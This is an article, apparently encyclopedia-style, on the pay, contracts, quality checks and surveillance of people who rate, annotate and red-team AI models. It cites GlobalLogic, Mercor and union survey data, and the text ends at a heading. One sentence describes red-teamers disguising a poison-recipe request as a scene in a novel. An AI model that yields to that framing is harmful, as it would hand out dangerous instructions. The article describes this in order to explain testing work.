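# Working conditions and collective organisation of AI raters and red-teamers

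## What raters, annotators and red-teamers do, and who employs them

AI companies pay raters to judge the answers of AI systems, annotators to label data, and red-teamers to provoke the systems into misbehaving. The companies use the results to train and test their models. Few of these workers have a contract with the company whose model they work on. They usually work through an outsourcing firm, a staffing agency or an online platform. Such work predates chatbots, and Google relied on raters for its search engine long before it had one. Amazon opened Mechanical Turk, one of the first large platforms for small paid online tasks, in 2005, according to Silva's investigation for the Dutch research organisation SOMO, *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*.

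In one task, a rater sees a user's question, such as whether ibuprofen is safe for someone with kidney disease, and two answers from a chatbot. She looks up the facts, finds that the second answer leaves out a warning, marks the first as better and types a sentence or two explaining why. She then moves on to the next pair. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, a contractor in India says the job is to "analyze, validate, and compare two answers" from two models. A former worker on Google's Gemini told The Christian Science Monitor that the work was like marking a paper that a high schooler had plagiarised from the internet.

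The rater may have no medical training. In December 2024, GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm that supplies raters to Google, told them to stop skipping prompts that require specialist knowledge. They instead had to review the parts they understood and note that they lacked the expertise, according to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area*.

### From one judgement to a trained model

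The record of the rater's choice is a preference label: for this prompt, answer A beat answer B. One label is worth very little. Developers collect them in bulk and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The usual method gives every answer a single number, its reward r, and takes the probability that a rater prefers A to B to be

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning. An answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible.

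Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next. The chatbot produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training procedure shifts the chatbot towards high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Nobody needs to read the answers at this stage. The basic version of the method also uses only the rater's choice, not their written reasons. A label from someone who spent ten minutes checking the facts counts as much as a guess, unless the developer can tell them apart.

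A developer can also use the same clicks to decide whether to release a new version of a model. Raters compare answers from the current version and its intended successor, and the successor's test score is the share of prompts on which they prefer its answer.

Rating is one kind of annotation, which means attaching labels to data. An annotator might draw boxes around the pedestrians in a street photograph, or mark where each speaker starts and stops in a recording. A red-teamer instead tries to make a model behave harmfully or wrongly, perhaps by presenting a request for a poison recipe as a scene in a novel, and records what worked so that the developer can fix the fault or add the method to a test. "Data worker" is the general term for raters, other annotators and red-teamers, and for the content moderators who often work for the same firms.

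Since most of these judgements have no answer key, developers lean on agreement: how often different raters give the same judgement on the same item. Raw agreement flatters the raters, because two people who pick between two answers by tossing coins will still match half the time. The standard correction subtracts the matches that chance would produce and divides by the room that was left for improvement:

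κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agree on 75% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.5. Raters who agree often can still be wrong, for example when they all follow the same misleading instruction or when none of them has time to check a fact.

### Who the employer is

A developer can employ raters directly, but public examples are hard to find. Silva concludes that AI companies rarely employ data workers directly and rarely disclose whether they do the work in-house. In 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta all refused to name the annotation services behind their models.

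More often the developer hires a vendor, meaning a company that supplies data workers or their output. Appen, TELUS Digital and Sama are traditional outsourcing vendors, which assign their own staff or contractors to a client's project. A vendor that needs people quickly can get them from staffing agencies. Agency workers do the same tasks under the same managers as the vendor's employees, but the agency pays their wages and keeps a cut.

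In the remaining arrangement, workers have no employer. Platforms such as Clickworker, Outlier and Mercor sign them up as independent contractors, who take tasks when there are any. Outlier, which is owned by the data company Scale AI, does not promise any work in its terms. Many platforms pay per task, and only if the client accepts the result, while Mercor pays by the hour. A British contractor whom AlgorithmWatch calls John joined Outlier in December 2024 at $15 an hour and, over three months, did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training. He therefore earned at most $11.25 an hour over all 48 hours, which is below the British minimum wage.

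Using public documents, Silva counted at least 30 vendors and platforms that supply five companies: 18 supply Amazon, 15 each supply Google and Microsoft, and others supply Meta and Nvidia, with many serving more than one. The count is surely too low, since it includes only relationships that became public. Vendors generally depend more on their clients than their clients do on them. A single technology client can account for 14% to 48% of a vendor's revenue, while the client divides its work among many vendors and can move it.

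### GlobalLogic's raters

Google's arrangement with GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi, is the best known, largely because its workers have talked. For years GlobalLogic supplied "generalist raters" to check Google's search results. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* reports that in 2023 GlobalLogic added "super raters", including writers and teachers, who review, edit and rewrite the output of Gemini and of AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results.

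Ricardo Levario, a former elementary school teacher, was among the first 25 super raters. He started on 1 May 2023, and by that summer GlobalLogic was hiring up to 20 people a week. When that proved too slow, it brought in staffing agencies (Fraizer, 2025, *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*). The union counted about 1,800 raters in February 2025 (Eidelson, 2025, *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*). Fraizer put the number at about 1,400 in May, after a round of layoffs.

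The agencies created a second, lower wage scale for the same job. Super raters hired directly by GlobalLogic earned $28 to $32 an hour, while those hired through agencies earned $18 to $22, according to workers' accounts to *Wired* cited in HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025). Fraizer separately reports that agency workers took home about two-thirds of their colleagues' wages, which is consistent with these ranges.

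The raters published their own survey in April 2025 with the Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter*. Generalist raters without a promotion earned between $16.00 and $19.57 an hour, with an average of $17.47. Super raters earned between $20 and $30, with an average of $21.85, and some who had joined in 2023 had started at $28 to $32. The super raters' average is close to the agency range, which suggests that the better-paid group had become a minority by then. The survey has no super rater below $20, although *Wired*'s range starts at $18. All of these figures come from workers, and the letter does not give the number of respondents. GlobalLogic declined to comment to either *Wired* or Fraizer.

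Super raters usually hold a master's degree or a doctorate. Fraizer nonetheless describes their work as the same kind that generalists do.

Contract status affected benefits as well as hourly pay. According to the letter, permanent employees had sick leave, holiday pay and paid time off; temporary staff on GlobalLogic's own payroll had only sick leave; and agency workers had none of these unless local law required it. A worker without holiday pay therefore lost six days' wages in six weeks over Thanksgiving, Christmas and New Year. Levario was classed as temporary for a full year. Raters have also described pressure to work faster, and more than 200 contractors lost their jobs in the summer of 2025. Google has consistently said that Hitachi, not Alphabet, employs these workers and is responsible for their conditions.

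How Google uses the ratings is not entirely clear. In *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army*, Tangermann quotes a spokesperson's statement to the *Guardian* that the ratings "help us measure how well our systems are working" and do not directly affect Google's algorithms or models. That describes testing, but Levario says his work was also used for training. He graded and rewrote answers, and drafted detailed instructions that went into training Google's products. Collecting rewritten answers would be odd if Google only wanted to measure performance. The two accounts may concern different people, since the spokesperson was referring to "quality raters", Google's long-standing term for those who judge search results. The spokesperson also ruled out only direct effects. If a company releases whichever version raters prefer, their preferences shape the product even when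 no label enters the training data.

### From two dollars an hour to four hundred

GlobalLogic's raters are paid somewhere in the middle of a very wide range. In 2023 *Time* found that OpenAI had paid contractors in Kenya less than $2 an hour to identify violent and abusive content, as Fraizer recalls. According to a 2025 investigation that Silva cites, workers in the Philippines who labelled data for Google's self-driving car division through Scale AI reported pay below the legal minimum and no health insurance or paid leave. A researcher who interviewed data workers for ADM+S, an Australian research centre, found that most did general tasks such as drawing boxes on images, often for A$6 a day or less, while a few specialists in rich countries, with doctorates or similar qualifications, earned A$400 to A$800 an hour.

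That specialist end of the market grew very fast in 2025 and 2026. Its best-known company is Mercor. Three 19-year-olds founded it in San Francisco in 2023 as a recruitment site for software engineers, and it turned to AI training when AI developers kept asking it for professionals. Early in 2026 it was paying around 30,000 people, from lawyers and doctors to cooks and osteopaths, for clients that included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Surge AI, Turing and Scale AI's Outlier compete for the same people. Riley's *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (2026) reports that Mercor raised $750 million in November 2026 at a valuation of $20 billion, double its valuation a year earlier.

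Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Roughly two-thirds of revenue goes to the contractors. These figures come from a financial document that The Information obtained and that *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarises for Chinese readers. If about 30,000 people worked in an average week, they would have averaged roughly $500 a week each. That seems too low for 30,000 people working full-time at expert rates, so either most of them work few hours or most earn far less than the headline sums.

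*AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that recruiters advertise that rate to attorneys. AITraining.jobs, a commercial job board, compares advertised rates every day. In its *The AI Training Rate Card* for 4 December 2026, the median offer to US residents for work in law, medicine and finance was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. The median advertised rate across all kinds of work was $50. Advertised rates do not show what people earn, which also depends on how many hours of work they get.

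Work often stops without notice. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 Chinese-language feature from 凤凰网, describes a content marketer, under the pseudonym Katya, who signed up with Mercor after losing her job to automation. She liked the work and the pay, but the project paused after two days, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. In an account that Longreads featured, the screenwriter Ruth Fowler counted seven projects on four platforms that hired and dropped her between February and April 2026. So a lawyer earning $400 an hour on a platform has less security than a permanent rater earning $28 at GlobalLogic, and no more assurance of work the next week than a contractor earning $15 on Outlier.

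### What people still judge in late 2026

Models now grade much of what other models produce, which has changed the work left for people. The change began with software, because a computer can check a program by compiling it and running tests, so a model can learn from millions of trials without a human rater. Financial analysis and advertising copy have no such test. To create one, AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write down in detail what counts as doing a job well, according to 凤凰网's feature.

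The product of this work is a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular task. A lawyer might specify in advance that an answer must name the governing statute, apply the right limitation period and warn about an exception. A grading model then checks any number of answers against the list, repeating the lawyer's judgement and any errors in it, much as a reward model does with preference labels. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on the Chinese data industry, describes the same change there, with demand moving from labels to tasks, simulated environments in which a model can practise, and "verifiers" that check the result automatically.

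Even in programming, people are still needed to check AI models' work and the tests used to evaluate it. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of coding ability, and an examination of 138 of its problems found substantial faults in 59.4% of them, according to 虎嗅网. AITraining.jobs' December 2026 advertisement *Coding Expert, AI Trainer at Sovrano AI, up to $100/hr* seeks programmers to judge whether an AI agent's software changes are correct and to grade failures such as weak tests and overlooked edge cases. Another of the site's advertisements, *Geophysics Expert*, offers $80 to $90 an hour through Mercor for designing and reviewing tests of how well models interpret mineral exploration data.

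People still do plain rating too. After her first project collapsed, Katya spent a Sunday night scoring conversations between a chatbot and real users on whether the chatbot followed instructions and struck the right tone. Many of the users were apparently people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* listed 4,968 open roles on 5 December 2026, with separate categories for evaluation, data annotation, red-teaming and robotics data. So people still write the criteria, audit the automatic graders, attack the models and judge matters of taste, tone and professional skill. Job adverts do not show how the total volume of judgements is split between people and models.

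Internal documents that *Wired* reviewed suggest that GlobalLogic was building a system to automate rating, according to HR Grapevine. Some researchers expect simulated environments to replace human feedback in certain areas, and in July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, which designs such environments. Demand for people has nonetheless kept growing. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and court Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

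### How many there are

No reliable count of this workforce exists. Mercor, for example, was paying about 30,000 people early in 2026 but claims more than five million experts in its network, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. The larger number presumably includes everyone who ever registered. Someone like Fowler, who was on four platforms within three months, would be counted in four such totals.

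Google does not publish its number of contractors. Shannon Wait, an organiser with the Alphabet Workers Union, gave Fraizer an informed guess that as many as 12,000 people might work on Google's AI through seven to ten firms. AlgorithmWatch refers to hundreds of thousands of people in AI training across the whole field. The World Bank's much larger estimate, 154 to 435 million, covers all kinds of online gig workers, including designers and translators who have never rated a model's answer.

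## How the work is assigned, timed and checked

A platform with hundreds of thousands of sign-ups must decide who gets a task, how long they may spend on it and whether to trust the answer. Details vary by vendor, but a rater usually takes a test, trains, waits for tasks, works against a timer and submits answers, which software, other raters or a reviewer then check. The vendor makes most of the decisions, within limits its client sets, and a rater may learn of a decision only when her tasks stop.

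### Tests and training

An AI system called Melvin interviewed Katya, the content marketer in 凤凰网's feature, for Mercor and asked specific questions about her CV. The job offer required a background check and monitoring software on her computer. Nobody told her whose model she was training, and the managers spoke only of "the client".

Some hiring tests have little to do with the job. *Whose AI Dream?* (2022), based on interviews with 25 Indian annotators, found that firms made applicants write short programs in languages such as C, although none of the 25 ever had to program at work. *PLLuM* (2025), which covers a family of Polish language models, describes a test closer to the task, in which candidates rated model answers on a five-point scale. The developers chose from 70 applicants by how well their scores matched a reference set, how clearly they justified the scores and how well they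 knew the subject. The new annotators then had to rate and rank 100 items with known answers before starting real work.

Clients on Amazon's Mechanical Turk could also filter workers by their record. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) admitted only workers with at least 500 accepted tasks and a lifetime approval rate of 90%. Under such a rule, one client's rejection, deserved or not, can make a worker ineligible for another client's tasks.

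Developers may leave assigning, timing and checking the work to the vendor. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose values and gather data, reports that in 2022 Anthropic's researchers themselves picked the most prolific workers from a group of Americans on Mechanical Turk and did not screen them for agreement. For Claude 3, the company instead said that outside platforms were responsible for "engaging and managing" the workers.

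Much of the American evidence on tests, training and timing comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by TechEquity, an advocacy group, and the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which belongs to the Communications Workers of America. Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. They tried out the questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and shared it through workers' networks. Respondents named 28 vendors, most often TELUS, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize.

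People with a grievance are probably more likely to fill in a union's questionnaire, so the percentages may be too high for data workers in general, by an unknown amount. A random sample of 160 would have a margin of error of about eight points, but that figure does not account for self-selection. The survey does establish that certain practices exist, and the interviews show how they work at particular firms. Comparisons between groups of respondents are also more reliable than the totals, since contractors and employees presumably heard about the survey in the same ways. The write-up contains some errors, such as giving the share of contractors as 23% in one place and 19% in another.

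Of the respondents, 53% said they got no pay for qualification tests and 26% said they got none for training. Unpaid training was far more common among independent contractors (56%) than among full-time employees (10%). Only about 30 contractors took part, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. A WeLocalize rater in Ohio said that employers "suggest" training instead of requiring it so that they don't have to pay for it. Outlier workers in five countries told AlgorithmWatch that their training and meetings were mostly unpaid. One in Portugal estimated earning around $4 an hour once all unpaid work was counted.

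Only 15% of the survey's respondents called their training highly effective, while 49% called it moderately effective and 36% not effective. Asked how often they received tasks they had not been adequately trained for, one in five said several times a day, another 26% several times a week and a further 37% at least once a month. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas said raters had to be 97% accurate, but their only guidance was Google Docs that did not cover many of the answers they saw.

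The Indian annotators in *Whose AI Dream?* had more formal training, usually two weeks on joining a firm and a few days before each project. Firms sometimes skipped the project training when deadlines were tight. Annotators who joined a project partway through then learned by sitting beside a colleague and watching.

### Waiting for tasks

A rater who has passed the test may still have nothing to do, and who pays for the idle time depends on the contract. *Making Data Work Count* (2023), a study based on 160 hours of observation in two Indian annotation centres, describes some contracts in which the client pays for a volume of work, such as 50,000 tasks a day, and others in which it pays for a number of people. One client with cashierless shops paid by headcount and told the centre each week how many annotators it wanted on each shift. The night shift was usually the largest, because North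 Americans were shopping then. If few shoppers came, the client still paid for the annotators on shift.

Platforms that pay per task don't pay workers for the time they spend waiting for one. Pulitzer Center's *Fuelling the AGI Hype* (2025), an investigation of the platform Mindrift, follows Tasneem (a pseudonym), a South African worker who spends much of her day refreshing an empty screen. When Mindrift announced a project called Elephant, workers had to post elephant emojis to show their interest, and slow ones missed out. Mindrift advertised more than 5,770 openings between March and July 2025, under only 238 job titles, and in July it celebrated its 10,000th member. The company replied that the supply of tasks fluctuates and that it needs a large pool because people typically work only a few hours a week. A large pool makes sense for Mindrift because it doesn't pay idle members, but each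 new member lowers the others' chances of getting a task.

In the American survey, 85% of respondents had to be on call when no tasks were available. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers and 26% spent more than eight, but only 30% were paid for that time. The median wage was $15 an hour and the median week had 29 paid hours, so a hypothetical worker at both medians would earn $435 a week. Three unpaid hours of waiting would reduce that worker's effective hourly wage to $13.59, and eight would reduce it to $11.76. Both figures are below the minimum wage in Missouri, which one respondent there gave as $13.75. Only 22 respondents had ever calculated their own rate with waiting included, and 73% of them believed it had fallen below the minimum wage at times.

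Waiting for tasks can also determine when people work. Krista Pawloski, a Mechanical Turk worker in Michigan, told the interviewers that people left their computers on overnight and started work at 3 a.m. if a good job appeared. She has since written about the platform's end in *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race*, published by In These Times.

### How client and vendor set the clock

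The client and vendor negotiate the time allotted to each task before most of the annotators have seen the data. The centres covered in *Making Data Work Count* called this benchmarking. A few annotators worked on a sample for about an hour, and managers averaged their output and proposed the result to the client as a target. Production began only once the client agreed.

Clients often wanted annotators to work faster. In a mapping project, benchmarking gave a rate of 50 tasks an hour, or 72 seconds each. The client expected 60 to 70 an hour, or 51 to 60 seconds each, and justified this by saying it had tried some samples itself. Another client reasoned that annotators who had managed 100 tasks an hour on earlier files could probably do more now that the task had changed a little.

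The vendor negotiates without the annotators and from a weak position, because it usually wants something else from the same client. A manager who holds out for 50 tasks an hour this month may have to ask for a bigger contract next month. One of the centres had five people on a project in 2012 and more than 1,500 working for that client ten years later. The other checked every task at its own expense, hoping the client would eventually pay for a team of checkers.

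The method is also flawed because nobody benchmarks how fast people work in their eighth hour. A senior manager at the Indian firm complained that people do not keep up their first-hour pace all day, let alone for weeks on the same type of task. Chandhiramowuli reports in *How is Data Work for AI Counted (and accounted for)* that a manager in India described six seconds as the "industry standard" for drawing a box around an object.

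According to *Whose AI Dream?*, some vendors set the target at the average output of a group of annotators, which more or less guarantees that many will fall short, and raised it once most people could reach it. One annotator's daily quota went from 30 images to 40, then 50, then 65. Labelling every pixel in a picture takes far longer than drawing boxes, yet the target could be the same for both. Annotators also had to redo rejected images on top of the quota.

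Managers sometimes enforce the pace directly. A team leader at one Indian centre told annotators that they could go to lunch only after completing 25 tasks an hour. In the United States, 69% of respondents to the union's survey had an allotted time, and more than half of those felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% skipped tasks or passed them on at least occasionally because the time was too short, and 33% did so every week. A worker for Digitive, one of GlobalLogic's subcontractors, recalled that the man in charge of rating projects for Google had warned, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job".

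Workers can lose pay if they exceed the time allotted for a task. A TELUS worker described being allotted five minutes to review a video that might last three hours. Someone who took ten minutes was paid for five, so a rate of $15 an hour effectively fell to $7.50. A former Outlier worker said some tasks expired after an hour and then paid nothing. They could rush, work unpaid or skip the task, and neither described any way to ask for more time.

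Respondents report feeling rushed, but only an experiment can measure how many errors this causes. Skipping tasks matters even if everyone who stays on a task gets it right, because people skip the long and difficult items, and the judgements on those items then come disproportionately from raters who are willing to be quick.

### Check items and the key

Once a rater has submitted her answers, the vendor needs to know whether they are any good. The standard tool is the check item, a task with a known answer that the vendor mixes in with the others. Suppose it gives her 20 of these and requires her to get 17 right. If she answers each one correctly with probability p, independently of the rest, her chance of passing is the sum of her chances of getting exactly 17, 18, 19 and 20 right:

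P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(20 − k), for k = 17 to 20

Here C(20, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of 20. For a rater who is right 80% of the time, the four terms are 0.205, 0.137, 0.058 and 0.012, so she passes with probability 0.41. A rater who is right 95% of the time passes with probability 0.984.

A single test therefore passes two in five of the raters whom a vendor with an 85% standard would want to stop, and hardly ever fails a good one. The 80% rater has only a 3% chance of passing four tests in a row. But the 95% rater, tested weekly for 50 weeks, has a 55% chance of failing at least once, so a vendor that suspended people after one failure would lose more than half of its best raters within a year. At least one TELUS worker in the union's survey faced weekly tests of this kind.

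Longer tests are more reliable. With 100 items and a pass mark of 85, the 80% rater's chance of passing drops to about 0.13. But someone has to write and verify all those answers, and the time the rater spends on them produces no new data. One rule of thumb is to set the number of check items at the square root of the number of labels the rater provides, so a rater who provides 400 labels would get 20. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues cite this rule in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021). They also warn that workers learn to recognise check items when a small stock is reused.

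All of this assumes that the answer key is correct. A check item measures agreement with the key, and whoever wrote it may have made a mistake or read the guidelines in an unusual way. Suppose each item has two possible answers and the key is wrong on three of the 20 items. The 95% rater loses a point each time she gets one of those three right, and her chance of passing falls from 0.98 to 0.47. If the key is wrong on four, a rater who never makes a mistake will always fail.

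Some answer keys come from agreement among earlier annotators rather than from an expert. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of annotation with AI assistance, gave each worker 20 items plus two check questions. For one of its two datasets, it used check questions on which 13 or 14 of 15 earlier annotators had agreed. The checks were meant only to test basic understanding, and the method is reasonable for that purpose. But items on which nearly everyone agrees are mostly easy, so the checks reveal little about how a worker handles hard ones.

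Clients can also reject work for breaking a rule that was never written down. An annotator in *Whose AI Dream?* labelled roadside grass according to the guidelines, but the client rejected the work because the team had not separated dry grass from gravel, a distinction the guidelines did not ask for. He objected that the distinction was sometimes useless, for instance behind a fence that a self-driving car would never get near, and his superiors attributed his objection to laziness.

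Vendors usually hide check items, so a rater does not know which answers counted or which she got wrong, and cannot dispute the answer key. Showing raters their results can improve their work. Hettiachchi and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to draw boxes around the faces in photographs, and compared several ways of improving the work, including bonuses and extra pay for crowded pictures. Only visible check items, which gave workers regular feedback on their accuracy, improved quality. The best version, which added warnings and bonuses tied to the results, made the boxes 7.5% more accurate than having no visible checks. The study covered only one type of task, with an objective answer. On matters of taste, feedback would teach raters the client's preferences, when the client may want to learn the raters' own.

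### Other raters and reviewers

When there is no answer key, the vendor can compare raters with each other. This can be automated, as in *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026), a study of common-sense judgements about how long things last. The researchers accepted only workers with approval rates above 95%, set a minimum of five seconds per task and collected five judgements on each. They then used a statistical model to estimate each worker's competence from the pattern of agreement, removed unreliable answers and recalculated until Krippendorff's alpha reached 0.6. Like κ, alpha is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

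A filter like this catches people who click at random, but it can also remove someone who keeps noticing an ambiguity that the others miss. Because the researchers kept filtering until agreement was high, the final agreement figure cannot show that the questions were clear.

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a review of annotation in language research, reports that researchers also settle disagreements by majority vote, by asking a third annotator or an expert, or by having the annotators discuss them. Of these methods, only discussion lets raters explain their answers before the disagreement is settled.

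Commercial vendors rely heavily on reviewers. At the Indian firms in *Whose AI Dream?*, a checker reviewed every label from four or five annotators, a senior checker then reviewed a random sample, and a project manager made a final check before delivery. One annotator, whose own daily quota was 65 images, said checkers had a quota of 250, which leaves less than two minutes per image in an eight-hour day. After the three rounds, accuracy was typically about 98%, and some firms demanded no errors.

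Human checkers catch some errors that scripts cannot. One annotation program used to shift the boxes out of place just before it crashed, and a checker who knew about the crashes could look out for this. But in the centres described in *Making Data Work Count*, whenever a checker changed a verdict, the centres counted the original as the annotator's error. Because they treated the checker as right by definition, the accuracy rate measured how often annotators agreed with checkers.

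Some workers can appeal their scores, though appeals may not help much. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business told AWU-CWA and TechEquity's interviewers that a reviewer without that expertise had marked down one of their answers. Outlier had an appeal process, but managers often advised people to raise their average by submitting more good work instead of appealing, because appeals took too much labour.

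### Scores and suspensions

The vendor combines these measurements into a score. The Indian centres rated annotators from 1 to 4 on productivity, accuracy and "goodwill", which included whether they helped colleagues and whether they often asked for time off. Annotators adjusted their work to the score. When one could not tell whether a product was a film or a video game, a colleague advised her to skip it, because a drop in accuracy would mean a meeting and a lecture. Teamwork counted only towards the goodwill mark. When three or four annotators worked together to check the bill of an adult shopping with three children, each followed one child through the shop's video footage, but the tracking system credited every task to one person.

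Those annotators at least had a team leader to ask. Only 14% of the American survey's respondents said their employer had made completely clear what they had to achieve to stay in good standing. Half found the metrics somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. In the feature that Longreads excerpted, Josh Dzieza of The Verge wrote of each platform's "unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics".

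A worker whose score falls, or whose account is automatically flagged, can lose access to the work. Among the survey's respondents, 31% had been suspended, and 88% of those were not paid during the suspension. A former Outlier worker logged in to find a notice about violating community guidelines. Support replied with what looked like a template. The worker also wrote to a favourite manager, who got the account restored after three months. This suggested to the worker that software had flagged the account and nobody had looked into it.

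A Nigerian worker identified as Blessing in the Pulitzer Center's investigation spent nearly three months on Mindrift's tests, then waited another month for her first task. She lost her account within six months of joining. Support told her that she had broken a rule but never said which, and she did not receive the roughly $140 she was owed.

### Why vendors watch so closely

Vendors have real reasons to supervise workers, most obviously fraud. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training platforms. One advertisement showed an Outlier dashboard and offered ready-made accounts and proxies, which disguise a user's location. A developer paying for a native German speaker's judgement may not get it if the account has changed hands. Qualification tests can miss this, because the original owner of a stolen or rented account has already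 passed them. Platforms also cite fraud as their reason for not explaining suspensions. Pawloski said Mechanical Turk workers were told that details would help scammers. That is partly right, since cheats could stay just below a published alarm threshold, but it does not explain why a platform should keep money for work it has already accepted.

Careless work is the other worry, and the way vendors pay contributes to it. Piece rates reward speed, as Hettiachchi and colleagues point out, so a vendor that pays by the task has to check quality. Experiments on whether higher pay improves quality have had mixed results. Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing, but the vendor then has to monitor speed, and may impose quotas, as a call centre does, to keep its prices low.

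Tracking can help workers too. Team leaders in India used the hourly counts to spot a slow tool or a confused annotator early. One looked out for people who had done only 30 or 40 of the day's 250 products by noon, because they would rush in the afternoon and make mistakes. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020), a guide for managers, recommends measuring each annotator's speed and quality and, when a team misses its targets, asking whether the guidelines, the project or the workforce should change. In the workers' accounts, managers mostly don't ask whether the guidelines or the project should change.

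Some monitoring goes much further than counting tasks. In October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria, which it announced in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*. The complaints refer to up to 19 trackers, which record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), a summary of Reuters reporting. DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of the whole work session. The complaints also allege that workers must repeatedly send identity documents and video of their faces to an outside firm without explanation.

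Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them (Popular AI, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, 2026). No regulator had found any wrongdoing by early November. Identity checks are an understandable response to people buying and selling accounts, and a record of keystrokes could expose someone who pastes in a chatbot's answers. The workers' agreement is a weaker justification, because anyone who refuses the monitoring presumably cannot do the work.

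## What pay does to the quality of ratings

Vendors monitor workers closely in part because of how they pay them, so a developer might hope to get better ratings through better pay rather than through close monitoring. That could mean raising the amount, paying by the hour instead of by the task, or adding a bonus for accurate answers. These changes have different effects, so an experiment on one is weak evidence about the others.

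### What a piece rate rewards

Suppose a client pays $3 for each comparison of two chatbot answers, however long it takes. A rater who spends 12 minutes on each finishes five an hour and earns $15. If she spends 20 minutes, because she looks up the medical claims instead of trusting the more confident answer, she finishes three and earns $9. Over a 40-hour week, she earns $240 less by checking.

Rejecting bad work helps less than one might expect. A fast rater earns more per hour than a careful rater whose work is all accepted, unless the client rejects over 40% of the fast rater's answers.

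An accuracy bonus can close the gap, but only if the client can tell careful work from rushed work fairly reliably. If careful answers always won the bonus and rushed ones never did, a $2 bonus would make the two speeds equally profitable. If careful answers won it 90% of the time and rushed ones 50%, the bonus would have to be $30. If the rate for rushed answers rose to 55% and the careful rate stayed at 90%, no bonus would be large enough, because the fast rater submits five answers for every three from the careful one and would collect more bonuses an hour.

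These calculations assume another task is always available. When tasks run out, a fast rater only starts her unpaid wait sooner. On platforms where tasks go to whoever claims them first, however, she will also have claimed more of them.

In *Counting on Consensus*, a review of how researchers measure annotator agreement, James (2026) says that flat payments per item leave slow, careful annotators with very low effective wages. James recommends hourly rates based on how long the work takes, with higher pay for complex items.

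The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the argument a general form. Their worker divides her attention between several activities, and the employer can measure only some of them. In a stripped-down version, a rater gives attention s to speed and attention c to care. The employer adds an amount a to her pay for each unit of speed and cannot measure care at all. Her payoff is

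fixed wage + a·s − C(s + c)

where C is what the total attention costs her. A unit of attention costs the same wherever she puts it, but only speed earns money. If a is above zero, she therefore gains by moving attention from care to speed until no care is left. If a is zero, she has no financial reason to neglect care. A fixed wage can then be the best contract even though the employer could measure speed perfectly.

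Their example was a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics expected would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and writing. They conclude that the harder it is to measure one activity, the weaker the rewards should be for other activities that compete with it for the worker's time.

The model is exaggerated, since most raters take some professional pride in their work. It also depends on workers putting in reasonable effort for a flat wage. A strict quota would bring back the reward for speed.

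There is little direct evidence on hourly pay versus piece rates. In experiments on Mechanical Turk, Mason and Watts (2009) found that a quota system, which pays only for a completed batch, produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate, but a quota is not an hourly wage. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, cite a well-known case that favours piece rates, in which a car-glass company switched from hourly wages to pay per unit installed and its workers' performance improved. That broadly fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, because a customer will notice a badly fitted windscreen, whereas a client may never learn that a rater skipped a fact-check. For raters, the case for hourly pay rests mostly on theory and on workers' accounts of rushing.

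### Whether more money buys better work

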